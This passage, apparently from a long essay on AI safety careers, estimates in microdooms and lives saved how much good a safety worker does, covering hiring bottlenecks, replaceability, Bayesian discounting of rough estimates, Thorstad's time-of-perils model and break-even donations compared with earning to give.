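Another commenter thought "talent-constrained" was a misleading term for employers like these, because they have plenty of applicants but lack the capacity to put them to work.

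### Applicants and vacancies in AI safety

Interest in AI safety jobs is growing faster than the number of people doing the work. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, by the founder of an AI safety organisation, applications to MATS are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of AI safety researchers is growing 1.25-fold. At those rates, the number of applications per researcher would roughly triple in three years.

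The growth in applications may be slower than that. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) shows completed applications rising from 1,184 to 2,210 over five cohorts, with a dip along the way. At about two cohorts a year, this is closer to 1.4-fold a year. The higher rate may include unfinished applications or cover a different period. At either rate, the number of applicants is growing faster than the number of researchers.

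MATS accepted about one in 18 applicants for summer 2026, down from one in three for summer 2022. Pivotal, another research fellowship, typically accepts about 3% and estimates that similar programmes accept 1–5%. People apply to several programmes, so their chance of getting into at least one is higher than these rates suggest.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the evidence from spring 2026, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, which is about as many as some estimates of the whole field. If the field has 3,000 workers and grows by a quarter a year, it adds 750 jobs, or about one for every three people finishing a fellowship. Turnover opens more jobs, and some people complete two fellowships or return to a doctorate. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety, but they faced less competition, and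 MATS is among the most prestigious programmes.

Few advertised jobs suit beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 openings at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Only 6%, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had senior titles. The count leaves out the large AI companies and jobs filled through personal contacts.

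The main reason seems to be a shortage of supervisors. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many organisations could not take on more juniors even when they had the money, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few before quality suffers. So they looked for people who needed almost no supervision, and relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who had worked with the candidate. Some larger organisations had room for more staff but could not get internal approval.

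An employer with many applicants may still lack a good second choice. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites anecdotal reports that general management and operations jobs attract hundreds of people, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Kairos and Constellation consider competent generalists one of the field's largest gaps, and announced a training residency for them in 2026. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that, in a 2025 survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, the people hardest to find included chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understood AI.

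Some fellowships reject more than nine in ten applicants and still leave places empty. Their selectors evidently think accepting the next applicant would be worse than leaving the place empty. They may be right, since a weak participant takes up a mentor's time. But if applications predict performance as poorly as they seem to in the MATS data, the selectors are probably also rejecting people who would have done well.

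### Adjusting the estimate

Three quantities are enough for a rough correction. Let w be the risk a worker would remove in the post, s the second choice's effect there as a share of w, and q the share of the second choice's effect that the field keeps because of the moves further down the chain. The worker's real contribution is

w · (1 − s · (1 − q))

For Ana, w is 10 and s is 0.8. The later moves remove another 5 microdooms, and Ben would have removed 8 in her post, so q is 5/8, or 0.625, and the formula gives 7, as before. The next table is for a worker who would remove 16 microdooms, the logarithmic model's figure for an average newcomer to a field of 1,100 people.

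| Second choice | Field keeps nothing | Field keeps half | Field keeps everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the post stays empty | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 70% as good | 4.8 | 10.4 | 16 |
| 85% as good | 2.4 | 9.2 | 16 |

A typical junior research post probably belongs towards the lower left. Many people want it, the employer cannot easily tell the best of them apart, and the shortage of supervisors limits how many of the others find work in the field. On these inputs, the figure for such a post might be 2 to 5 microdooms instead of 16. The 2025 memo *More sharing of top candidates* recommends that employers share the names of rejected finalists, which could raise q.

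An experienced research manager may add more than their own work. Suppose the post would otherwise stay empty, and the manager can supervise three juniors who would otherwise have left the field. If each junior achieves 30% as much as an average worker, the hire averts about 30 microdooms in total, 16 through the manager's work and 14 through the juniors', provided the employer can pay all four.

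A candidate with an offer can ask the employer how close the second choice was instead of guessing s from a survey. The recruiter who rarely saw two indistinguishable finalists encourages this, and says the organisation would generally be happy to tell candidates when it was close.

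## From risk reduction to lives saved and donations to other causes

Comparing a junior research post with a donation to malaria nets requires converting microdooms into lives saved. The simplest conversion counts only the roughly 8 billion people alive today. Averting one microdoom, a one-in-a-million chance that they all die, saves 8,000 lives on average. Saving as many with malaria nets, at $5,000 a life, would take $40 million in donations. By this conversion, a junior post that averts 2 to 5 microdooms, after allowing for the candidate who would otherwise have got it, is worth $80–200 million in donations.

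An engineer who gives away $125,000 a year saves 25 lives a year, or 250 in ten years. A safety worker would match that by removing about 0.03 microdooms over the same period. One who removes a single microdoom in a ten-year career does 32 times as much good as the donor by this measure.

The figure of 8,000 lives is probably too high. An existential catastrophe could leave people alive but permanently powerless, and one that strikes in 2090 would kill few of the people alive now. Malaria charities mostly save young children, who can expect to live nearly 60 more years, whereas the average person alive today has about 40 left. If only half of existential catastrophes kill everyone, and they happen two decades from now, so that the average person loses 20 years of life, then one microdoom saves 80,000 years of life. Saving 1,300 young children would save as many years and cost about $6.7 million.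 On these assumptions, the engineer's ten years of donations equal 0.19 microdooms, still far below 2 to 5 microdooms.

### Counting people not yet born

Extinction would also prevent future people from existing, and counting them can change the answer by many orders of magnitude. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the future could contain more than 10^16 lives even if humanity never leaves Earth. Using that figure, one microdoom is worth 10 billion lives, which is more than the number of people now alive. Saving that many lives at $5,000 each would cost $50 trillion.

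A commenter on the microdoom models supposed that 10^36 people could live in the Milky Way. Each second of a median safety researcher's work would then save about 10^22 lives. The commenter took this result as a reason to distrust such calculations, because most research has little value, someone else would often have done it later, and its influence usually fades.

If the future holds this many people, any worker who lowers the risk at all does more good than any donor to global health, so there is no point in estimating the size of the worker's effect. Estimates meant to persuade sceptics are therefore based on far fewer future people.

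### A student's estimate of $5 million a year

In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) tried to make every assumption modest. Hazem Hassan is the student whose default was that safety work lowers the risk by 5% per doubling. He was in his first year at the University of Pennsylvania, choosing between AI safety research and starting a company to donate the proceeds.

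The estimate starts from a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe. Hassan assumed his career would last only until the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, because by then the problem would be either solved or too late to solve. If he graduated in May 2029 and AGI arrived in about 2033, he would have 3.6 working years. He counted these as 1.7 years of an average researcher's work, because beginners produce less, and put the field's total at about 15,000 such years. He also assumed that only 30% of his contribution would be beyond what others would have done without him, which he called a judgement call.

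To estimate the number of people at stake, he assumed 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI would end humanity, which gives an expected 165 billion future people. He halved that number because he assumed a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would be permanent. Adding the people alive today brings the total to the roughly 90 billion he reported. The table multiplies these inputs together.

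| Input | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | 7,500 microdooms |
| Share removed by doubling the field's total work | 5% | 375 microdooms |
| His work, out of the field's total | 1.7 of 15,000 years | 0.061 microdooms |
| Share that is additional | 30% | 0.018 microdooms |
| People at stake | 90 billion | 1,650 lives |
| Cost of saving a life by donating | $4,000 | $6.6 million |

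Hassan's published total is $13.6 million, about twice as much. Part of the gap may come from using 5% as the effect of a doubling. In a comment under the post, he said his model uses 7%, which would raise the total implied by his inputs to $9.3 million. One of his tests also fits 7% better. He reported that lowering the risk to 0.38% cuts the yearly figure to about $2.5 million, and that lowering the effect of a doubling to 3% cuts it to $1 million. If he made the second change on top of the first, the result would be $1.1 million starting from 7% and $1.5 million starting from 5%. Even with 7%, his published total is about one and a half times the implied total, and his explanation doesn't account for the rest of the gap.

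He then adjusted for how AGI would affect the value of donations. If AGI had not arrived by the end of his career, a donation to GiveWell's charities would keep its full value. If it had arrived and gone well, he guessed that the donation would keep only 10% of its value, because AI would soon have solved global poverty anyway. If it had caused a catastrophe, a child saved from malaria would have gained about two years of life instead of 58. The probability-weighted average of these cases is 74% of a donation's full value, which raises the effective cost of saving a life to $5,400. To match his career, a donor would therefore have to give $18.4 million over 3.6 years, or $5.1 million a year. The inputs in the table imply about $2.5 million a year.

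Hassan had attributed the 0.75% to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but in May 2026 one of its members told him that the group's actual estimate was 25% and that even its most optimistic member had given a figure above 0.75%. The group's AGI forecast was also from January 2023, not January 2026. Hassan couldn't remember where the 0.75% had come from and thought that other numbers in the post were probably wrong too. He now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

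At 25%, the results are 33 times higher. The career removes 0.61 microdooms instead of 0.018, and the published $5.1 million a year becomes $170 million. But 0.75% is still a reasonable figure for a sceptic, whoever it came from, because it lies between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%.

The sceptical version depends heavily on counting future people. If only the 8 billion alive today count, removing 0.018 microdooms saves about 150 lives, and a donor could match the career by giving $220,000 a year. Some software engineers and many founders could afford that. So the conclusion that almost nobody could match a safety career by donating holds if a reader either accepts the higher risk or counts future people, but not if they do neither.

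One reader took the result as a reason to do safety research rather than fund it, until another pointed out that the donations in the comparison went to GiveWell. A third suggested that, under Hassan's model, donating much less than $1 million a year to AI safety would do more good on average than donating $5 million a year to GiveWell.

### An estimate in years of life

Another rough estimate from April 2026 measured the value of an hour of safety research in years of life instead of lives. Its author spent a couple of hours on the calculation.

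The low case assumes that 8.3 billion people have 40 years left each and that extinction would come in 30 years. Preventing it would save the last ten of those years for each person, or 83 billion years of life. The author assumed the field had a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point, and divided the credit among 10,000 researchers working for 20 years. In expectation, each researcher would save 830 years of life, or about 40 per year of work, which is one adult's remaining life. A donor could match that with a few thousand dollars a year.

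In the middle case, extinction is ten years away, people live longer and the population is growing, so about 500 billion years of life are at stake. The field has an even chance of lowering the risk by five percentage points, and 2,500 researchers share the credit over five years. Each researcher then saves a million years of life per year of work. At 40 years per life, that is 25,000 lives, or one for every five minutes at work. A donor would have to give £62.5 million a year to match that.

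The two cases differ by a factor of about 25,000. The larger cut in risk accounts for a factor of 250, and the smaller field, the shorter careers and the earlier date of extinction account for the rest. The author also considered a high case, in which people live until the heat death of the universe, but abandoned it because the numbers were too large for a calculator.

Both cases are averages, since they divide the field's total effect by its headcount. Sempere (2026) does the same in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which he wrote some years before posting it. He guessed that the AI safety community had lowered existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points and had 300 to 10,000 members. The geometric midpoints of those ranges give about 0.8 microdooms per member, but the extremes run from 0.01 to 67. SoGive, the charity analysts who commissioned the work, thought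 the community might have achieved more than he guessed, with fewer people.

The next table compares these estimates with the microdoom models and the engineer's donations. The last column counts only people alive today, at $5,000 a life.

| Estimate | Microdooms per career | Average or marginal | Donations that would save as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microdoom model with unequal workers | 286 | Average | $11 billion |
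| Microdoom model, logarithmic | 49 | Marginal | $2 billion |
| Microdoom model, linear | 10 | Marginal | $400 million |
| Years of life, middle case | 10 | Average | $400 million |
| Sempere, middle of ranges | 0.8 | Average | $32 million |
| Hazem, with 25% risk | 0.61 | Marginal, after replacement | $24 million |
| Engineer giving $125,000 a year for ten years | 0.03 | Not applicable | $1.25 million |
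| Hazem, with 0.75% risk | 0.018 | Marginal, after replacement | $0.7 million |
| Years of life, low case | 0.01 | Average | $0.4 million |

The averages are too high for a newcomer. On the logarithmic curve, the middle case of the years-of-life estimate falls from 10 microdooms to 1.3 for the next person to join, and Sempere's falls from 0.8 to about 0.1. The estimates also assume careers of different lengths, from 3.6 years for Hassan to 20 in the low years-of-life case. Adjusting for career length puts Hassan's sceptical version ahead of the engineer, because its 0.018 microdooms come from only 3.6 years of work, but the low case is still far behind the engineer.

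Nearly all the authors guessed how much risk the whole field removes and divided that among its workers. The nine estimates are therefore not independent measurements, and their spread mostly reflects how optimistic the authors were about safety work.

### What funders would pay

Another way to price risk reduction is to ask people who fund it. In a 2021 online discussion, participants said how much effective altruists should be willing to spend to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, or 100 microdooms. The person who asked was comfortable with $100 million and inclined to go to $300 million for an urgent opportunity, but leaned against $1 billion. A grantmaker reportedly gave similar numbers in private. Someone else's gut feeling was about $1 billion.

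Another participant started at $50–100 million, but lowered their answer to $25–50 million after deciding they would not take $100 million away from existing work in exchange for that reduction. Yet another estimated that losing $2 billion would raise existential risk over the next century by 0.13 points, or $154 million per 0.01 points.

Some answers were far higher because they were based on the value of the lives at stake. At $5,000 per life for 7 billion people, reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth $3.5 billion. Open Philanthropy had valued saving the world at $200 trillion, which makes the same reduction worth $20 billion.

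Sempere thinks people have confused what a reduction in existential risk is worth with what funders should pay for it. He once estimated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but he could buy an excellent pair for under $500. Similarly, spending $20 billion to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points might beat spending it on global health and still be a terrible purchase if other projects could do the same for $100 million.

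He proposed three thresholds of his own for how much the community should pay to reduce existential risk by 0.01 points. The minimum is about $5.4 million, because the community should be willing to spend all its money to remove all existential risk. The middle threshold is about $27 million, his median estimate of what the same reduction costs through ordinary technical safety research. The maximum is about $3 billion, based on an imagined project that employs 10 to 100 million people for decades and removes the risk completely.

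| Basis of the price | For 0.01 points | For one microdoom |
|---|---|---|
| Spending everything to remove all risk | $5.4 million | $54,000 |
| Technical safety research, median estimate | $27 million | $270,000 |
| Answer after reversing the question | $25–50 million | $250,000–500,000 |
| Gut feelings about current grants | $100 million–$1 billion | $1–10 million |
| Largest project humanity could mount | $3 billion | $30 million |
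| Lives of people alive today | $3.5 billion | $35 million |
| Open Philanthropy's value for saving the world | $20 billion | $200 million |

In 2018, leaders of effective altruism organisations valued an additional AI safety researcher at a median of $2.5 million, which provides a check on the gut feelings. At $1–10 million per microdoom, such a researcher would remove 0.25 to 2.5 microdooms. Different people answered the two questions three years apart, and neither group had measured anything. Still, their answers suggest that people who hire and fund safety researchers don't believe the highest estimates of what one researcher achieves.

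### How far to discount a rough estimate

The person who built the microdoom models wondered why GiveWell doesn't recommend AI safety organisations, since they seem to save far more lives per dollar than malaria charities. He suggested that GiveWell limits itself to socially acceptable causes with very sound data. A reader replied that GiveWell had a deeper reason, which its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had explained in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011).

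Karnofsky argues that a rough estimate should count for less than a solid one, even if the rough estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate applies this principle by treating every beer as if it already had ten average reviews of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores 3.97, while a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. Three reviews are weak evidence, so the first beer's score is pulled most of the way back to the average.

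For charities, the adjustment starts from a prior, which is what someone believes about the good an action does before seeing the estimate. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the adjustment for GiveWell. If the prior and the estimate's error both follow bell curves, the best combined figure is an average of the prior's mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. An estimate with twice the prior's standard deviation gets a quarter of the prior's weight.

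Estimates of a career's effect range over orders of magnitude, so it makes sense to apply the rule to their logarithms. Suppose someone's prior is that a safety career removes 0.1 microdooms, give or take one order of magnitude, and a model then gives 10, give or take two. On a logarithmic scale to base 10, the prior is −1 and the estimate is 1, with weights of 1 and 1/4:

(−1 × 1 + 1 × 0.25) / 1.25 = −0.6

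The combined median is 10^−0.6, or about 0.25 microdooms. This is only two and a half times the prior, although the estimate was a hundred times the prior. Even so, 0.25 microdooms corresponds to saving the lives of 2,000 people alive today, or to donating $10 million, which is eight times what the engineer gives in ten years.

The outcome depends on the prior. In the table below, the model's estimate is always 10 microdooms and the prior is uncertain by one order of magnitude. Each entry is the combined median in microdooms, which can be compared with the engineer's 0.03.

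| Prior | Estimate uncertain by one order | By two orders | By three orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

Under a prior of 0.001 microdooms, a typical safety career saves eight lives. Judging by the median, someone who starts with that prior and considers the microdoom models very rough should prefer the donations. Under a prior of 0.1, a typical safety career saves 800 lives, four times what Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise estimated for their first million dollars of giving.

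Karnofsky admitted that it is hard to decide which group to average over. For a deworming charity, it could be other deworming charities, all health charities or everything people do to help others. Supporters of safety work can object that a prior taken from ordinary jobs is unfair, because few jobs address a danger to 8 billion people that only a few thousand are trying to reduce. That is a good reason for a higher prior, but the microdoom estimate already includes the size of the danger and of the field, so using them to raise the prior as well counts them twice.

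Medians also understate the case for direct work. In the main example, the combined mean, which also counts the small chance of achieving a great deal, is about 2.1 microdooms, eight times the median. With a prior of 0.001 and an estimate uncertain by two orders of magnitude, the mean is about 0.05 microdooms, so direct work narrowly beats the engineer after all. But the mean depends on the far end of the curve, where nobody has any evidence. Without a prior, an estimate with a median of 10 and an uncertainty of two orders of magnitude has a mean of 400,000 microdooms, which would mean that one average worker removes 40 percentage points of risk. Such an estimate therefore needs a prior, and the exact shape of the curve is a poor basis for choosing a career.

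GiveWell also used the rule against Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magic to harm an enormous number of people if refused. By a naive calculation, the victim should pay, because a large enough number outweighs any small probability. With bell curves on an ordinary scale, larger threats eventually count for less. If the claimed value and its error are both X times the standard deviation of the prior, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), which is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, a bigger claim always raises the adjusted value, but only slightly. Raising the model's estimate from 10 to 1,000 microdooms would lift the combined median only from 0.25 to 0.63.

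Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that whether a safety career is a mugging of this kind depends on the chance that one particular person averts catastrophe, so a high risk of catastrophe doesn't settle the question. He thinks this chance is high enough that a safety career isn't a mugging, since the outcome is still undecided and most people are only a few acquaintances away from someone who can influence it.

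*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* defends acting on chances of about one in a million. Airline pilots train for emergencies that most of them will never face. By the essay's estimate, an engine failure leads to a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, yet nobody thinks the pilots are being fooled. This argument covers a worker who removes one microdoom, but the sceptical version of Hassan's estimate gives a chance of about one in 54 million. The comparison also leaves out that engineers know from millions of flights how often engines fail and what training achieves, whereas AI safety workers have no such record.

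We may not get better evidence soon. In the discussion of *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, the grantmaker Claire Zabel pointed out in 2025 that AI changes too fast for estimates to stay useful. A line of research can go out of fashion within a few years, and an organisation that works with one political party can lose most of its value after an election. One of the studies GiveWell relies on took about eight years from start to publication.

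### If the danger never ends

Estimates that count future people assume that there will be many of them if humanity survives AI. The philosopher David Thorstad questions this. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a model in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v · (1 − r) / r

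In Thorstad's model, the future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. A high risk can therefore be a reason to spend less on reducing it, because a civilisation that survives this century will probably perish in one of the next few. People who think humanity is in great danger often take this as a reason to spend more.

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does the same amount of good whatever the risk is, so halving it from 20% to 10% is worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher, because the gain is the size of the cut times v/r.

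The model also makes the microdoom a poor measure, because a microdoom is a change in total risk over all time. If every century is equally dangerous, extinction is certain eventually, so strictly speaking nothing anyone does this century can remove even one microdoom. Reducing this century's risk could still delay extinction and so let more people live. A fairer measure in this model is what humanity gains if this century's risk falls by one in a million.

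At current birth rates, about 13 billion people are born per century. With a constant 20% risk, the one-in-a-million cut gains about 66,000 lives. That is eight times the 8,000 lives from counting only people alive today, but far below the 10 billion implied by Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future people. It would take about 760,000 centuries for that many people to be born at current rates. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk part 1* calls Bostrom's calculation "badly misleading", though not strictly false.

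Thorstad considers several ways to defend the larger estimates. If each century is more valuable than the last, reducing risk is worth more, but a high risk still keeps the total modest unless value grows extremely fast. Lowering the risk in every future century by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth only five ninths of one century.

The most promising reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", an idea Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, risk is high now because new technology has given people the means to destroy themselves, but it will fall once they learn to manage that technology. Thorstad accepts that this would make reducing risk extremely valuable, provided the dangerous period is short and almost no risk remains afterwards. He compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who faces the same daily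 chance for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on surviving the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might do better to enjoy the time left.

The table converts his results into lives, using 13 billion births a century.

| Risk in later centuries | Lives gained by cutting this century's risk by one in a million |
|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 66,000 |
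| 20% for 20 centuries, then 0.1% | about 260,000 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% | about 11 million |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | about 110 million |

One possible reason the risk would fall so far is that humanity will grow wiser, as Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hope. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, finds this too vague. Uniting every country, for instance, would give decision-makers a reason to care about more people, but China and India each already have more than 15% of the world's population, so the number of people their decision-makers have reason to care about would rise less than sevenfold.

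A second argument, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that richer societies gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more and more on safety until risk falls towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for a time of perils. He objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when most people worried about extinction blame technology, and that it assumes societies spend the right amount on safety. Countries tend to underspend on it because most of the benefit goes to foreigners and future generations.

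The third argument matters most for work on AI. Advanced AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage every other danger. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote but leaves it open, because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. Many people who work on AI risk believe something like it, so he hasn't yet addressed their main reason for expecting a long future.

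Uncertainty about which model is right also favours the larger estimates. Someone who gives a 1% chance to the version with two dangerous centuries and a 0.1% risk afterwards should add about 110,000 lives to the value of the one-in-a-million cut, which is more than the 66,000 from the constant-risk model. Karnofsky distrusted this kind of reasoning, in which most of the value comes from a small probability of a huge payoff. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that people who doubt the reasoning behind an action should be more hesitant to take it, even after lowering the probability of a payoff to allow for that doubt.

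Someone choosing between AI safety and malaria nets may not need to settle any of this. Thorstad's argument limits the value of future generations, but it doesn't affect the value of saving the 8 billion people alive today. At 0.61 microdooms, a career saves about 4,900 of them, many more than the 250 the engineer would save by donating. At 0.018 microdooms, 3.6 years of work saves about 150, compared with 90 for the engineer over the same period and 180 for a donor twice as generous. The choice depends on how long humanity is likely to last only if the risk reduction is near that low end.

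## Comparing direct work with donations to AI safety

If the engineer would give to AI safety instead of malaria nets, the comparison is between the amount of safety work the donation would bring about and the amount they would do themselves. The simple model below was built for this comparison and does not come from the literature.

### The break-even donation

The model has three inputs. The full cost of a post, c, is a year's salary, overheads, management and computing for one worker. The conversion rate of money, e, is the number of average worker-years that an extra donation of c actually brings about. It can be below one because the group that receives the money may fail to find anyone suitable, or because other donors give less in response. The worker's quality, q, is their output as a multiple of the average worker's, so an average worker has a q of 1. (The letter q meant something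 else in the formula for replaceability.)

Suppose that donors pay for the post. In a year the worker does the work of q average people, but uses up c of the donors' money, which would otherwise have brought about e worker-years. The field's net gain is q − e. If the same person took a well-paid job and donated D a year to AI safety, the field would gain e · D / c. The two gains are equal when the donation is

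D* = c(q − e) / e

This is the break-even donation.

The formula does not include the number of microdooms that an average worker removes. If that number is m per year, the job removes m(q − e) microdooms and the donation removes m · e · D / c, so m cancels as long as it is above zero. The choice is therefore the same across the last section's whole range of estimates, from 0.01 to 286 microdooms per career.

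When a worker leaves, donors have c more to spend, but replacing the worker's output costs cq/e. The difference, D*, is what the worker has to donate to make up for leaving. If c is $200,000 and e is 0.5, replacing an average worker costs $400,000. The old budget for the post covers half of that, and the departing worker has to donate the other half.

The table gives break-even donations per year for a post that costs $200,000.

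| Worker's quality | e = 0.9 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average (q = 0.5) | below zero | $0 | $800,000 |
| Average (q = 1) | $22,000 | $200,000 | $1.8 million |
| Twice the average (q = 2) | $244,000 | $600,000 | $3.8 million |
| Five times the average (q = 5) | $911,000 | $1.8 million | $9.8 million |

At a rate of 0.9, safety groups lack the money to hire all the good applicants they find, so nearly every $200,000 puts another researcher to work. An average researcher who leaves for a software job and donates $25,000 a year does slightly more for the field than by staying. A research manager who achieves twice as much as the average worker would have to donate $244,000 a year to make up for leaving, so most people in that position would do more by staying.

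At 0.5, half of each donation achieves nothing. A group might search for a year before filling a new post, or spend part of the money on raises for people who would have stayed anyway. Matching an average researcher's impact would then take $200,000 a year, or half of a $400,000 salary. At 0.1, rich funders already support nearly everybody they consider worth supporting, so another person's donation mostly saves them money. Few people other than successful founders and traders can give $1.8 million a year.

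A negative entry means that the worker's budget would do more good if it were spent elsewhere. At a rate of 0.9, a worker half as productive as average would help the field by leaving, even if they donated nothing.

The break-even donation depends on the ratio of q to e, so halving e has the same effect as doubling q. In *Preparing for a Flush Future*, Anschell (2026) thinks it isn't far-fetched that doubling the funding for a cause would halve the value of the next donation. Such a halving of e, from 0.9 to 0.45, would raise the break-even donation for an average worker from $22,000 to $244,000.

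Most people have a better idea of how much they could donate than of e, so it is easier for them to solve for the conversion rate at which the two options do equal good, which is e = qc / (c + D). If the actual rate is higher, donating does more good.

| Yearly donation | Tie for an average worker | Tie for a worker twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| $20,000 | 0.91 | 1.82 |
| $125,000 | 0.62 | 1.23 |
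| $500,000 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| $1 million | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The $125,000 a year that Jeff Kaufman donated while at Google would therefore have done more than an average safety worker if e was above 0.62. It would have done more than a worker twice as good only if $200,000 brought about more than 1.23 average worker-years, and an ordinary grant can't be expected to bring about that many.

People who are unsure about e should use its average value. Someone who thinks 0.9 and 0.1 are equally likely should use 0.5, which gives a break-even donation of $200,000 for an average worker. Averaging the break-even donations for 0.9 and 0.1 instead gives $911,000, which is far too high because it leaves out how much good the donation would do if e were 0.9.

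### Who pays, and who else would do the job

The comparison so far assumes that the post would not exist unless this worker filled it, and that donors pay for it. The next table relaxes both assumptions, again for an average worker in a $200,000 post.

| Situation | Break-even | e = 0.9 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors pay, and the post would otherwise not exist | c(q − e) / e | $22,000 | $200,000 | $1.8 million |
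| A company or government pays, and the post would otherwise stay empty | cq / e | $222,000 | $400,000 | $2 million |
| A second choice 85% as good would take the post | c(q − s) / e | $33,000 | $60,000 | $300,000 |

When a company or government pays a safety worker's salary, that salary doesn't use money that would otherwise fund safety work. If the worker leaves to earn to give, their salary doesn't become available to the field, so their donations have to make up for all of the lost output.

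In the last row, s is the quality of the second choice. The employer pays the salary whoever gets the job, so the worker adds only how much better they are than the second choice, which is roughly what the 2024 survey asked employers to value. The break-even is higher if the second choice would take another job in the field instead.

The last row matters most when e is low. A field with plenty of money but too few managers tends to have both a low conversion rate and a fixed number of jobs. If a nearly equal candidate is waiting for the same job, an average worker is worth $300,000 a year in donations, rather than the $1.8 million that the low rate alone would suggest.

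One forum commenter argued that earning to give should be a strong default, because a hire who does no better than the next-best candidate adds nothing. The commenter made an exception for scarce specialists, mainly in research, and thought the exception applied less to general management and operations. This reasoning is sound for crowded junior posts, but AI safety employers report that competent generalists are among the hardest people to find, so the exception probably covers more managers than the commenter thought.

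Estimates for jobs at AI companies need a further correction. A company will pay for some safety work whoever applies, because the work protects its business. An extra person who does this work may therefore add very little, and so may a donor who funds it elsewhere. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* makes a similar argument about both workers and donors, but says it applies much less to work aimed specifically at existential risk. The essay still argues for having people who care about that risk in these jobs, since others might aim for good scores on safety metrics and hide real problems instead of fixing them.

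People can also do safety work and donate, as a commenter on Koehler's *Why and how to earn to give* (2023) pointed out. Each dollar that a safety worker donates raises the break-even by a dollar, provided it does as much good as the earner's dollar would. Kaufman's *Donating 80 while it still counts* reports that he and Julia Wise drew on their savings to donate 81% of their income in 2025, three years after he left Google. They gave far less money than they used to, but Kaufman thinks changing jobs was well worth it.

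Taking a lower salary has the same effect as donating to one's employer. Kaufman did this for a while, starting with a 10% cut and later going to 75%, but stopped because he wanted more choice about where the money went.

### Donors who choose better or worse than average

The model assumes that a donor's money does as much good as anyone else's. If a donor's money does g times as much good per dollar as the average donation, the break-even amount is D*/g. A donor who picks projects half as good as the average has to give twice as much.

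Some small donations have done very well. In August 2023, four people gave $143,000 through Manifund, a platform for small public grants, to start a research group called Timaeus. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new alignment organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) treats the original grants like shares in a start-up and estimates that they are now worth $7.6 million, 53 times the amount given.

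That 53-fold multiple measures how much a later funder was willing to pay, not how much risk Timaeus removed, and Manifund chose the example with hindsight. A fairer comparison, also using the essay's figures, is with the $5.2 million that Manifund's grantmakers of this kind have had available to spend so far. Even if every other grant achieved nothing, $7.6 million would be about 1.5 times that total. With g at 1.5, the break-even for an average worker at a rate of 0.5 falls from $200,000 to $133,000, which is a useful reduction but much smaller than 53-fold.

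Richard Ngo, a researcher who cashed out some of his OpenAI shares in 2025, tried to raise g by relying on his own judgement. Ngo's *My 2025 donations so far* (2025) lists about $460,000 of grants, $360,000 of it his own money. At first he gave partly to projects that he thought the whole community should support. He later decided to fund people whose research he found unusually exciting, because he controls only a tiny share of the field's money and has spent a long time developing unusual views. In hindsight, he would have given one group about half as much and would not have sponsored a public debate. He next planned to hire research assistants for himself, which combines donating with direct work.

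A donor can also move money to a different kind of safety work. In the earlier illustration, one more technical worker removed 4.8 microdooms and one more non-technical worker removed 11.5. On those numbers, a technical researcher who would have to give $200,000 to technical research could achieve the same by giving $83,000 to policy work. This result depends only on the ratio between the two microdoom figures, so doubling both would not change it.

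### What a year of safety work costs

The break-even donation is proportional to c, and $200,000 was only an illustration. Recent job advertisements give a better idea of salaries.

| Job | Advertised yearly pay |
|---|---|
| All open roles at 80,000 Hours, May 2026 | $90,000–253,000 |
| Senior research engineer, Center for AI Safety | $170,000–230,000 |
| Senior research scientist, Center for AI Safety | $200,000–250,000 |
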